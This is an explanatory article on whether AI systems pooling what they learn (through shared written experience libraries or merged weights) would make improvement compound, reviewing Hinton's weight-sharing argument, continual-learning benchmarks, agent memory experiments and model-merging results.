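# Pooling what many AI systems learn: whether it would compound, how fast, and when people expect it

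## What does it mean for AI systems to pool what they have learned?

Pooling means combining what separate AI systems have learned so that all of them can use it. The systems may be different models, but most discussion concerns many copies of a single model working in different places. People take years to pool knowledge through teaching, books and apprenticeship, but software can in principle do it far more directly. Some writers expect that once AI systems learn from their daily work, pooling will make them all improve faster and faster.

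Suppose a company runs ten thousand copies of a model and gives each a different job for a day. One copy reconciles a shipping firm's invoices, another takes bookings for a dentist, and another looks for bugs in a bank's software. Overnight, the company combines what the copies learned. The next morning, every copy can do all ten thousand jobs, so the one that took bookings can also reconcile invoices.

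Much of this already exists. Anyone with enough hardware can run ten thousand copies of a model and give them different jobs. When training a model before its release, developers routinely have many copies work through different material at once and merge the results as they go. A copy can also write notes during the day for other copies to read. The missing part, at least in anything like this form, is an overnight procedure that turns a day of ordinary, messy work on thousands of different jobs together into lasting changes inside the model, without damaging its existing abilities.

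### How a model learns, and when it stops

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on these networks, explained in a radio interview, WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), that programmers write only the fairly short code that determines how the network changes its weights. The largest models have trillions of weights, whose values come from the training data. What a model has learned is spread across all of its weights, so no single weight stores a fact such as the capital of France.

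A copy is one running instance of a model. Because the weights are numbers, copying them is no harder than copying any other large file, and copies of the same model start out with identical weights. Hinton said in an interview with Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), that one could store the weights on a tape, destroy every machine the model ran on, build new machines later and load the weights onto them. The result would be the same system with the same knowledge.

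Training and use are separate phases. In training, the developer starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the model behaves usefully. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from January 2026, notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Freezing helps preserve the model's behavior, because if every remark from a user altered the model, malicious users could soon teach it to be abusive, and well-meaning ones would probably gradually undo its original training.

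A frozen model can still learn from the text it is given. If a user pastes in a firm's rules for handling refunds, the model will follow them for the rest of the conversation. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. It is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, already an old model by the time of the Transformer article, could take in about 25 novels. But the model's weights don't change, so it loses what it learned once the text is gone. Chatbots that seem to remember a user from last month are looking up stored notes. Transformer compares this to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

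Continual learning means that an AI system keeps learning from use after its release, and that what it learns lasts and builds on earlier abilities without erasing them. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Since a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, adjusting them to fit something new disturbs what they held before, and the loss can be sudden and nearly complete. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in large language models. Brains seem to avoid this by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

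Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old material in with the new, or by leaving the main weights alone and training a small set of extra ones. These methods work well enough for modest updates, but researchers disagree about how close a full solution is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning, so he has a stake in the answer. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was much less optimistic when the publication *Transformer* asked about Nested Learning, a design that Google published in November 2025 to wide excitement. Liu thought it probably just makes a model forget a little less. Liu also thinks forgetting is only part of the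 problem, because a system that learned as people do would have to gather training material from its own experience and work out what problem it was facing, whereas today people prepare the data.

### Hinton's bandwidth argument

Hinton makes the best-known case for taking pooling seriously, based on a comparison of how much information can pass from one mind to another.

A person's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections in their brain, which nobody can transfer directly to someone else. A teacher can only produce sentences, and the pupil has to adjust their own connections until they could have produced something similar. This makes education laborious, because a sentence carries very little information. Hinton puts it at roughly 100 bits, according to a summary of one of his talks on the site Stellar Moments, where a bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question.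 In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes Hinton in 2023 on how long and painful it would be to pass a whole knowledge of quantum mechanics from one person to another.

Copies of a digital model can also share what they learn by exchanging changes to their weights. Each copy looks at different data and works out how its weights would have to change to learn from it. The copies then send one another these proposed changes, and every copy applies the average. If one copy would raise a certain weight by 0.03 and another would lower it by 0.01, both raise it by 0.01. Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has learned from data it never saw. In a 2026 podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies of a model with a trillion connections share "of the order of a trillion bits".

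At 100 bits a sentence, a trillion bits is ten billion sentences. A teacher who said one every five seconds, day and night, would need nearly 1,600 years. Hinton also uses an analogy, retold in Stellar Moments, in which a thousand students each take a different one of a university's thousand courses. Because they keep sharing weights as they learn, they all end up knowing all thousand courses.

Sharing weight changes between networks works only if the networks match. A weight is useful only in combination with all the others, so a change to one weight helps another network only if the weight at the same position plays the same part there. This is true of copies of one model, but generally not of two models that began from different random numbers.

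Brains cannot pool knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and their cells behave differently. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper on a new way of training networks, Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for any system whose learned knowledge works only on the hardware that learned it. An engineer could build AI hardware this way, using analog parts that vary between devices and letting each device learn to use its own peculiarities. Such hardware might run a very large network on a few watts, but the weights it learned would be useless on any other device and would be lost when the hardware failed. Digital computers use much more energy to behave alike, which allows weights learned on one to be used on another.

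Networks that do not match can still share some of what they have learned through distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the other's outputs. The student network copies the teacher's full spread of probabilities, not just its top answer. If the teacher labels a photograph 90 per cent wolf, 9 per cent husky and practically zero per cent teapot, those probabilities reveal something about how it relates the categories that the label "wolf" alone would not. But in the abstract of his MIT talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes education of this kind as "a slow and painful process", and credits the sharing of weight changes with letting chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person.

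Sharing weights does transfer far more bits than speech, and copies on separate hardware already do it so that developers can process very large datasets in parallel, as Hinton points out in *Can the brain do weight-sharing?*. But the trillion bits transferred may hold much less than that in new knowledge. The Hinton paper also notes that teaching a network to pick an image's correct partner out of a million candidates takes only about 20 bits of information. Likewise, if a copy spends a day on a job and hears 500 times whether it succeeded or failed, those verdicts contain at most 500 bits, however many weights change in response. The copy may learn far more from the documents it reads along the way, but it is still limited by how much there was to learn that day, and a wider channel between copies doesn't change that. Counting a sentence as 100 bits also understates speech, because a listener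 who already knows the subject can learn a great deal from a few words.

The other difficulty is that the sharing Hinton can point to happens during training, on material that developers have collected. Popular versions of the argument tend to leave this out. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said in the remarks that Brown reports. A listener could easily conclude that one chatbot knows by the afternoon what another learned that morning. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a critique on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, criticizes Hinton for this. It says that released models do not learn in real time, that stored conversations only make them seem to, and that learning comes in bursts when a company prepares a new version. It adds that one server's experience might call for raising a weight while another's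 called for lowering it.

The critic is right about released models. The worry about conflicting changes is weaker as stated, because averaging routinely resolves such conflicts during training, though it is much less clear that it would resolve them after the copies had spent a whole day apart on different jobs. The critic also says that the copies are never exactly the same, because different chips give very slightly different results. This seems minor, since pooling requires each weight to play the same role in every copy, and tiny rounding differences don't change that.

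### Learning, pooling and compounding

People who write about this subject often treat claims that need separate evidence as one. Transformer, for instance, suggests that a continually learning model, deployed at scale, could "exponentially hasten" changes in the labour market. That conclusion rests on at least two assumptions beyond the model's ability to learn on the job.

The claim that AIs can learn on the job is about individual copies. It is true if the dentist's copy is better at bookings in its second month than in its first, and stays better, even if the other 9,999 copies learn nothing from it. Clients might forbid the company to move lessons from one customer to another, or the lessons might concern one dentist's habits and be useless elsewhere. The AIs would then resemble a human workforce, in which each employee gains experience and takes most of it with them when they leave.

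Pooling concerns what passes between copies, and it can happen even if the systems don't learn on the job. Ordinary training already pools lessons on an enormous scale without any such learning. Lessons may travel as changes to weights or as written notes, and the two routes have very different strengths.

A pool of lessons compounds if what the copies have already learned raises the rate at which they learn more. A pool can be huge and useful without compounding. If each of ten thousand copies adds one new lesson a day, the pool grows by 10,000 lessons every day, and a graph of its size is a straight line. In practice growth might well slow, as copies in similar jobs kept finding what others had already found. Suppose instead that the existing lessons help the copies to learn, so that each day's gain is 1 per cent of whatever the pool already holds. The pool then doubles about every 70 days,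 and so does the daily gain. In symbols, if *K* is the size of the pool, *N* the number of copies, *a* what each learns in a day and *r* the daily growth rate (here 1 per cent), the first pool grows at the constant rate *aN*, and the second at the rate *rK*, which rises as *K* does. The open question is whether the second equation describes how real lessons accumulate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that pooled learning across the economy could set off this kind of growth, which he calls a broadly deployed intelligence explosion.

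Patel's scenario is easy to confuse with an older and better-studied one, the software intelligence explosion. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe this as a loop in which AI systems do research that improves AI software, and the better software yields more capable systems that do better research, without needing better chips. They argue that progress accelerates only if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. They estimate a chance of about 50 per cent that software alone would meet this condition, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The main delay in the loop is training a new leading model, which takes about three months.

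That loop could continue even if every model's weights were permanently frozen at release and none learned from its users, so long as each generation was better at designing the next. A compounding pool would instead grow from experience of work, such as processing invoices or booking dental appointments, and could do so with human researchers still in charge of all the algorithms. Its speed depends on how many copies are in use, what they can learn from their jobs, and whether customers allow those lessons to be shared. The two processes could also run together, since AI research is itself a job and copies doing it would have lessons to contribute.

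## Can AI agents share lessons by writing them down?

Agents can already share lessons in writing, without any change to a model's weights. An agent here is a model that works in a loop, where it takes an action, such as running code or searching the web, sees the result, and acts again. An experience library is a collection of lessons that agents have written down and stored where other agents can read them.

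### How an experience library works

Suppose the copy that takes bookings for a dentist puts a two-hour procedure into a half-hour slot, and the dentist complains. The agent, or a second model that reviews the day's record, treats the complaint as a judgment of the outcome and writes down the lesson that agents should check how long a procedure takes before offering a time. A program stores the lesson in a library with a note of when it applies. A week later, another copy working for a different dentist searches the library for advice on scheduling, and the program adds the lesson to the text that copy reads before it starts. This is ordinary in-context learning, so the second copy does better only while the lesson is in its context. A lesson can also be a small program, which the next agent runs instead of reading.

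*CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, was an early demonstration of an agent learning from its own written notes. The agent did tasks such as growing a plant in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation, and kept notes between attempts. On repeated attempts at the same task, it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reflected on its failures, by 23 points. CLIN's notes also raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points.

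*FLEX* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) built a more elaborate library. One model attempts a problem several times. A second model, the critic, has the correct answer and uses it to work out why the failed attempts failed. It gives advice in general terms, and the first model tries again. A third model, the updater, discards exact duplicates, merges entries that nearly match, and files the rest by how general they are, from broad strategies down to single facts. It puts lessons from successes and warnings from failures in separate zones. An agent facing a new problem searches from the broad strategies down and usually reads about five entries at each level.

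After practising on 49 old competition problems, an agent with the library, running Claude Sonnet 4, scored 63.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. The model alone scored 40 per cent, and an agent without the library scored 50 per cent. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the agent with the library solved about four more than the agent without it. In a chemistry test on working out which ingredients would make a given molecule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 20 per cent alone, 23 per cent as an agent without a library, and 30 per cent as an agent with one.

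Their results on a set of school arithmetic problems are less encouraging. Over five passes through the practice material, the library grew from 1,001 to 1,904 entries. Accuracy on the practice problems rose from 81.2 to 94.2 per cent, but accuracy on unseen problems rose only from 81.3 to 83.3 per cent. Most of what the later entries added apparently helped only with problems the agents had already seen. The critic also had an answer key, which few jobs provide; a dentist, for example, may never notice that a better appointment slot was free.

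### What ten agents gain over one

Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, ran the most direct test of pooling. They work at Kioxia, a Japanese memory-chip maker that would benefit if AI systems stored more. They took ExpeL, an existing agent that saves records of its successes and draws rules from them, and let ten such agents share one memory. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that usually requires combining facts from more than one article. Each agent took 50 questions in its own shuffled order. For comparison, a single agent worked through all ten shuffled lists, 500 questions in total. Averaged over eight runs, the sharing agents reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, a rate the single agent reached only after all 500.

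Both arrangements used 500 attempts, but sharing saved time. If a question takes a minute, the ten agents could in principle finish in 50 minutes, while the single agent would need more than eight hours. The shared lessons were no more useful than those one agent would have drawn from the same 500 attempts.

The design nearly guarantees this. The published success rate is that of the last agent in each round, which could already read what the other nine had just learned. Copies with the same weights and the same memory are interchangeable, so it makes little difference whether the 500th attempt is made by the last of ten agents or by a single agent working alone. Agents working at the same time would do slightly worse, since none could read what the others were still learning. The ten lists also seem to contain the same 50 questions, an overlap that would be rare in real jobs, so late in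 the run an agent could look up a successful answer to the question it was working on.

### Handing a library to someone else

One advantage of written lessons over weight changes is that they can move between models with entirely different internals. Cai and colleagues gave agents libraries that other models had built, and every borrowed library raised the score. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 60 to 66.7 per cent on the AIME with a library from Claude Sonnet 4, which was the weaker model at the start. It got the same score with its own library. In the chemistry test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12 to 23 per cent with a library from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to 18 with its own. GPT-5 rose from 12 to 15 per cent with the same Claude library. The AIME test had 30 problems and the chemistry test had 100, so a few lucky answers could change the order of these results, but it would take a lot of luck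 to make all of them positive.

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a longer and more open-ended task than exam questions, surviving and exploring in the video game Minecraft for 30 game days. Each group had three agents and began with an empty library. The agents played in separate copies of the world and could exchange knowledge but not objects. They acted by writing short programs, and at dawn the game paused while they reviewed the day. Each agent kept private notes about its own camps and mines, wrote general lessons for the group, and saved programs that had worked. The group received these programs immediately and unaltered. Every two days, another model merged the written lessons. It combined duplicates, noted which lessons more than one agent had confirmed, and checked whether contradictory lessons applied in different conditions, such as day and night.

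The hardest goal was to enter the Nether, a dangerous second world. Entering it requires a diamond pickaxe, then obsidian, which forms when water meets lava, and finally a portal built from the obsidian. The table gives results for ten groups (30 agents) in each condition. All the agents ran the same model.

| Condition | Deaths per agent | Agents with diamond tools | Agents with obsidian | Agents in the Nether |
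|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 16.2 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| No sharing between agents | 17.4 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Written lessons shared word for word, unmerged | 17.6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| No memory at all | 27.9 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the improvement in survival came from having a memory, and sharing added little. Six of 30 agents obtained obsidian with sharing, compared with two of 30 without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues say that ten runs are too few to tell how much each part of the system contributed. On two of the four models they tried, fewer agents got diamond tools with the full system than without any memory.

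The agents used one another's work. By day 30 each could call on about 132 programs, of which it had written about 44, and 62 to 65 per cent of its calls went to programs by the other two. That is close to the two-thirds expected if agents ignored who had written each program. The paper describes the group's knowledge as compounding, but the number of programs grew in almost a straight line. That isn't evidence of compounding, though it doesn't rule it out, because the count doesn't measure how good the programs were.

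When agents were working toward diamond tools, sharing lessons word for word did worse than not sharing at all. The authors suspect this is because one recurring mistake appears as several similar entries, and the useful rule takes up little of what an agent reads. In apparent contrast, Yamanaka and colleagues found that an agent limited to 100 document look-ups answered more questions about a company's rules correctly when it saved whole documents than when it saved only the part that answered the current question. Both results seem likely to be correct for their material, since any sentence in a rulebook may answer a later question, but another record of a repeated mistake, such as falling into lava, adds almost nothing.

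Yuan and colleagues then gave one group's lessons and programs to a new group running a different, weaker model, and compared it with a group that started from nothing. Each group had nine agents. Those that inherited the lessons died an average of 19.7 times each, compared with 25.7 for the others, and seven of them found diamonds, compared with three. Only one agent, an inheritor, obtained obsidian. But all the main runs used a single world seed, the number from which Minecraft generates its landscape, so nobody knows how well the lessons would work on another map. The system also processed about 4.2 times as much text as agents without memory and took 1.6 times as long.

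### How much agents learn from experience

Pooling cannot help much if an agent gains little even from its own experience. Ordinary tests can't measure that gain, because a strong model may score well without learning anything during the test.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses six long tasks built around facts that no model could know in advance. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so remembering how the database works can raise its score. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent remembers becomes wrong.

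They run every system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once starting afresh on each question. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25 per cent because it has made a quarter of the possible improvement. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of the task kept in its context, gained 25.4 per cent. The same model gained 18.2 per cent when it had to rely on a notepad that it kept itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent with the full history and 7.8 per cent with a notepad. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, cost the most to run and gained 8.6 per cent. In a task about disease studies, no system learned much, and spurious correlations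 seem to have misled them.

These models date from early 2026, and each worked only from its own experience, but other tests suggest that the value of a shared library would also depend heavily on how much the jobs overlap. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on coding, online research and reasoning about language. It compares ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences built so that the solution to an early task is a component of a later one. Differences between memory designs were clear in the purpose-built sequences. In ordinary sequences, and on tasks held back for a final test, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse.

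Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, found that when agents repaired several recurring kinds of faulty code, an instruction learned from one kind could spoil work on another. Showing agents only the lessons for the kind of task they were working on, without changing the lessons, raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of trials, this arrangement beat a single memory for all tasks by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the single memory was on average very slightly worse than never updating.

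Newer models make better use of notes. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research group Epoch AI, agents play an obscure board game ten times, and only the last two games count. An agent cannot keep all ten games in its context, so it depends on notes and summaries of its earlier play. Epoch measures learning by comparing the agent's score with that of one that plays only two games, both of which count. In July 2026 the difference was around zero or negative. An outside audit that month found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. By October, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models two or three more. In *ContinualSkillBench*, stronger models also benefited more reliably than weaker ones from maintaining files of skills.

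### Notes in today's products

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software, both use memory files that last from one session to the next. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a typical arrangement. Every new agent on a project receives a short file of standing facts and preferences, which points to much longer documentation that the agent can search. Skill files similarly store instructions for procedures, sometimes with small programs attached, which an agent can open when a task calls for them.

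*AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* (Shivam, September 2026) reports that companies have begun to generate written lessons automatically. Microsoft's service for running agents has a "procedural memory" that examines records of past work for successful patterns, wasteful detours and missing steps, and writes procedures from what it finds. Microsoft measured an improvement of about 5 per cent on two tests. Google's Dream-RSI uses the record of an earlier search for solutions as a simulator, so an agent can test a new search strategy against known results without repeating the work. Large groups of agents working on a common problem already exchange findings through message boards.

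Most of these memories serve one user, one project or one company. They are useful, but a 5 per cent improvement is far from a workforce whose members all know what any one of them has learned.

### Could notes ever be enough?

Patel thinks AI agents cannot share lessons by writing them down, and compares the problem to learning the saxophone. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel describes how a child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student had to leave at the first mistake, and the next student, who had never touched the instrument, got a written account of what went wrong. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel maintains that even an endless line of students could not write a text that would let the next one play well at the first try. At some point the experience has to go into the brain, which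 for an AI would mean its weights. In the earlier essay, Patel also reports that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement the two had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change. Patel expects such summaries to work better in software engineering than elsewhere, because so much of the job is text.

The researchers Nathan Lambert and Daniel Paleka, the policy writer Dean Ball and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagree. They think context, notes and skills will be enough. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz says he thinks missing context and trouble with particular tasks hold AI back more than a lack of intelligence does, and that people could fix much of this quickly if they put in the work.

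*Prosaic Continual Learning* develops this view in some detail. People have to store what they learn in long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, whereas a model can hold several novels. A model with room for a million tokens (pieces of words) might need half of that space for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of essential notes on each, the notes will take 50 days to fill the other half. By then a better model may be available to take over the notes and compress them. The author concedes that this works only partly today because good notes are hard to write, since a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not. But developers could train this ability directly by rewarding a model according to how well the next copy does with its notes.

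The results so far give some support to Patel's point that notes can lose a lot. In Continual Learning Bench, three models worked both with a full history and with a notepad. Two gained much less with the notepad, while the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained slightly more with it, 9.4 per cent against 6.2. Two of the Minecraft agents that shared unmerged lessons had the complete written procedure for making obsidian, and matching programs. They followed the procedure for days and failed, much like the student with the saxophone, although clutter in what they were reading may have caused the failure.

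But the stronger claim, that a chain of notes cannot build up competence, looks too pessimistic for many kinds of work. The board-game agents got better by reading what they had written earlier, and within a few months the gain from doing so rose from nothing to as many as five objectives. Patel's saxophone example also suits his argument unusually well, because playing the instrument depends on trained lips and fingers. A Minecraft agent, by contrast, can save a working program for building a shelter, and the next agent can run it without practising.

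Nobody has shown that notes can produce deep expertise. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests chess as a better test than the saxophone. A model can pick up the rules from its context and play a passable game, but it cannot reach the level of the best human players by reading, and the commenter sees no sign that larger models are getting there. The essay's author replies that a model which wrote down the reasons for its mistakes would keep improving. Epoch AI has some evidence on this. Until September 2026 it also let models play 18 games instead of ten, but it dropped the longer runs because the extra games made little difference. Models released since then may be able to learn from the extra games, but earlier models' learning levelled off well before mastery.

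Even if context is enough for one worker, it may not be enough for a pool. At the essay's rate of 10,000 tokens of notes per agent per day, ten thousand copies would write 100 million tokens daily, a hundred times what the model in the example can hold. Each copy would have to pick out the small fraction that matters for its job, and the code-repair agents with a single shared memory went wrong at this step.

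## Can lessons be combined inside a model's weights?

Notes help only when an agent finds and reads the right one. A lesson in the weights is always available, takes up no room in the context, and may include skills that nobody can put into words. Suppose each of the company's ten thousand copies adjusts its own weights as it works. By evening the company has ten thousand slightly different models that it has to combine into one.

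### Averaging the changes

The simplest method is to average what changed. All *N* copies begin the day with the same weights. By evening, copy number *i* has moved away from them by Δ*i*, a list with one number for every weight. The company then computes

new weights = old weights + (1/*N*) × (Δ1 + Δ2 + … + Δ*N*)

and loads the result into every copy. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, give the same formula for merging models that different teams have trained from a common starting point. Researchers call the starting point the base model and the separately trained versions specialists.

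If copies of a model each take one training step on equal amounts of data, averaging their changes gives exactly the result of training a single model for one step on all the data together. Each copy computes its gradient, which is how fast the error on its data would rise as each weight increased, and moves its weights in the opposite direction. Its change is −η × (its gradient), where η is a small step size, so the average change is −η × (the average gradient). Because the copies had equal amounts of data, the average gradient is the gradient of the error on all the data, and a single model would have taken the same step. Hinton's argument about copies sharing what they learn depends on this.

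The match breaks down at the second step, because each copy now computes its gradient from its own altered weights. A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows what can go wrong. Its output is *a* × *b*, and the correct output is 1. Both weights start at 0.5, so the output starts at 0.25. One copy adjusts only *a* and the other adjusts only *b*. After each copy raises its weight to 0.51, it outputs 0.255, and averaging the copies (0.505 for both weights) gives almost exactly the same output. But if they continue until each outputs exactly 1, the first copy has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, and the second has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2. Their average has both weights at 1.25 and outputs about 1.56.

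A large network has billions of weights that work together. Copies that train apart for a long time drift from their shared starting point, and each may find a good solution that doesn't fit with the others'. The damage they do to one another when merged is called interference.

### One lesson among ten thousand

Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. Suppose the dentist's copy learned to check how long a procedure takes by raising one weight by 0.5. (A real lesson would involve many weights, but the arithmetic is the same for each.) If the other 9,999 copies left that weight alone, the average raises it by only 0.5 / 10,000, or 0.00005, which is too little to improve anyone's bookings. If half the copies had learned the lesson, the average would keep half of the change. Plain averaging therefore works best for lessons that many copies have learned independently, and those least need pooling.

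Repeating the lesson would add it to the pool only very slowly. If the dentist's copy relearned it in full every day and the company merged every night, each merge would close one ten-thousandth of the remaining gap, and closing half the gap would take about 19 years. Ordinary training also dilutes rare examples, but it runs for a great many steps, and common examples affect the weights less and less as the model gets them right. A rare example keeps producing errors, and so keeps changing the weights, until the model has learned it.

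Adding the changes up without dividing by *N* would keep the lesson at its full 0.5, but it would also keep every other copy's changes at full size. If each of the other copies had randomly moved the same weight up or down by 0.01 while learning its own job, those changes would typically add up to about 1, twice the size of the lesson, because the random parts of a sum grow with the square root of their number, and the square root of 10,000 is 100. Adding also overcounts changes that copies have in common. If a thousand copies each raised a weight by 0.1, the sum would raise it by 100. In task arithmetic, engineers multiply the combined change by a coefficient and look for a value that works. The coefficient scales the lesson and the noise together, so it cannot separate them.

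Other methods are designed to resolve the conflicts before combining the changes. TIES drops each model's smallest changes, picks a direction, up or down, for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. A weight that only one copy moved can then keep its full change, but among ten thousand copies there would be few such weights. DARE deletes a random share of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Both methods need little computing, but they discard changes without testing what those changes do.

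Distillation combines lessons through training instead of arithmetic on weights. The company would record how each copy responds to its own kind of work, then train one student model to give the same responses. This requires running every copy, paying for the student's training, and asking the questions that bring out each new lesson. A thousand examples from each of ten thousand copies would make ten million, of which perhaps a handful would involve a long dental procedure. The student also needs examples of tasks it could already do, or it may forget how to do them.

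### From phones to a "collective AI"

These problems existed before chatbots. In federated learning, many phones or other devices each train on their own data and send only their weight changes to a central server, which combines them. This keeps personal data on the device and saves bandwidth. The devices usually all learn the same task, such as predicting the next word a person will type, so their changes have much in common.

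Rostami, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition*, let agents learn different tasks and share what they learned without a central server. In their system, CoLLA, each agent keeps a set of reusable components and builds the model for each task from a few of them. The task's weights are *L* × *s*, where *L* holds the components and *s* is the recipe for combining them. Neighbouring agents exchange their versions of *L* and adjust them toward agreement, but keep their recipes and raw data private. When an agent improves a component for one task, it helps every neighbour whose tasks use that component. The models were linear, much simpler than a modern language model, and all the agents had to learn synchronously.

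The Lightweight Lifelong Learner, which Yunhao Ge, Laurent Itti and colleagues published in 2023, keeps lessons from diluting or overwriting each other by never merging them. All its agents have the same large frozen network. Each trains a small module for each new task and sends it to the others, with a summary of the inputs it is for. The recipients store the modules side by side and choose the one that matches each input. But the store grows with every task, and a lesson in one module doesn't improve performance on tasks that other modules handle.

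Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, brought this work together in a proposal for a society of AI systems. Many small units, running on local devices, would each learn throughout their lives and request knowledge they lacked from one another. Losing one unit would do the group little harm, and no unit would have to repeat another's dangerous mistake. They suggest measuring how much faster *n* agents reach a given level of performance than one agent does. A speed-up of more than *n* would mean the agents gained something beyond dividing up the work. Yamanaka and colleagues' ten agents with a shared written memory were almost exactly ten times as fast as one.

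Soltoggio and colleagues leave open the hardest questions, which are how one agent among millions would find out which knowledge is relevant to it, and how it would take that knowledge in without forgetting what it already had. Learning during use also requires extra memory and computing on the device while the device does its job.

### What happens when researchers merge language models

Merging is now common among people who build on openly available models, and at least one company, Cohere, has used it to make a commercial model. The results vary greatly.

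*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of two to eight specialist models. Fifteen of the merged models scored about as well as their base model or better on six general tests, and seven did far worse. One of the seven averaged the weights of a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both built on Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model with about 7 billion weights. The base model averaged 68.0 on the six tests, and the merged model averaged 49.5. On a separate set of competition mathematics problems, the two specialists solved 53.6 and 41.4 per cent, and the merged model solved 5.8 per cent.

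They also tested drift directly by training one copy of a smaller model on Japanese web pages and another on medical abstracts. During training, they computed an interference score from the size of the two models' changes and how much those changes disagreed. At a fixed learning rate, the score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so four times as much text roughly doubled it. After a billion tokens each, the two models could still be merged safely. The researchers then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for up to another billion tokens. Each model got better at its own subject, but the merged model scored 20.3 points below the base model, a collapse the interference score had predicted.

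Image models behave similarly. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), specialists trained for 2,048 steps were 1.6 points more accurate at their own tasks than specialists trained for 256. But with several common methods, merging the less trained specialists produced a model about 3 per cent more accurate than merging the more trained ones. This complicates pooling, because the copies that have learned the most from a job may be the hardest to merge.

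Lee and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM, which averages the changes and then removes or shrinks any that are small compared with the disagreement between specialists. On the mathematics and coding pair, it restored the average score to 67.8. It does this mainly by changing the model very little, as the repaired update is 2.2 per cent of the size of the plain average. Shrinking the plain average to that size restored the general score just as well, although PRISM was better at coding. The repaired model beat the base model on all four coding tests, so it kept some of what the specialists had learned. But it solved only 30.2 per cent of the competition mathematics problems, fewer than either specialist.

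#### Merging more models

Cao and colleagues merged eight specialists at a time and measured how much of its own skill each one lost. The average loss was 10 to 25 per cent with most methods. They also drew 25 random groups of eight from a public collection. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one skill fell by more than 30 per cent, and only one group kept every skill within 10 per cent of its original level. Losses could vary widely between skills in the same merge. When they merged eight versions of a 14-billion-weight model, accuracy at judging whether a film review was favourable fell from 97.1 to 95.1 per cent, while accuracy on a test of what pronouns refer to fell from 84.5 to 12.7 per cent.

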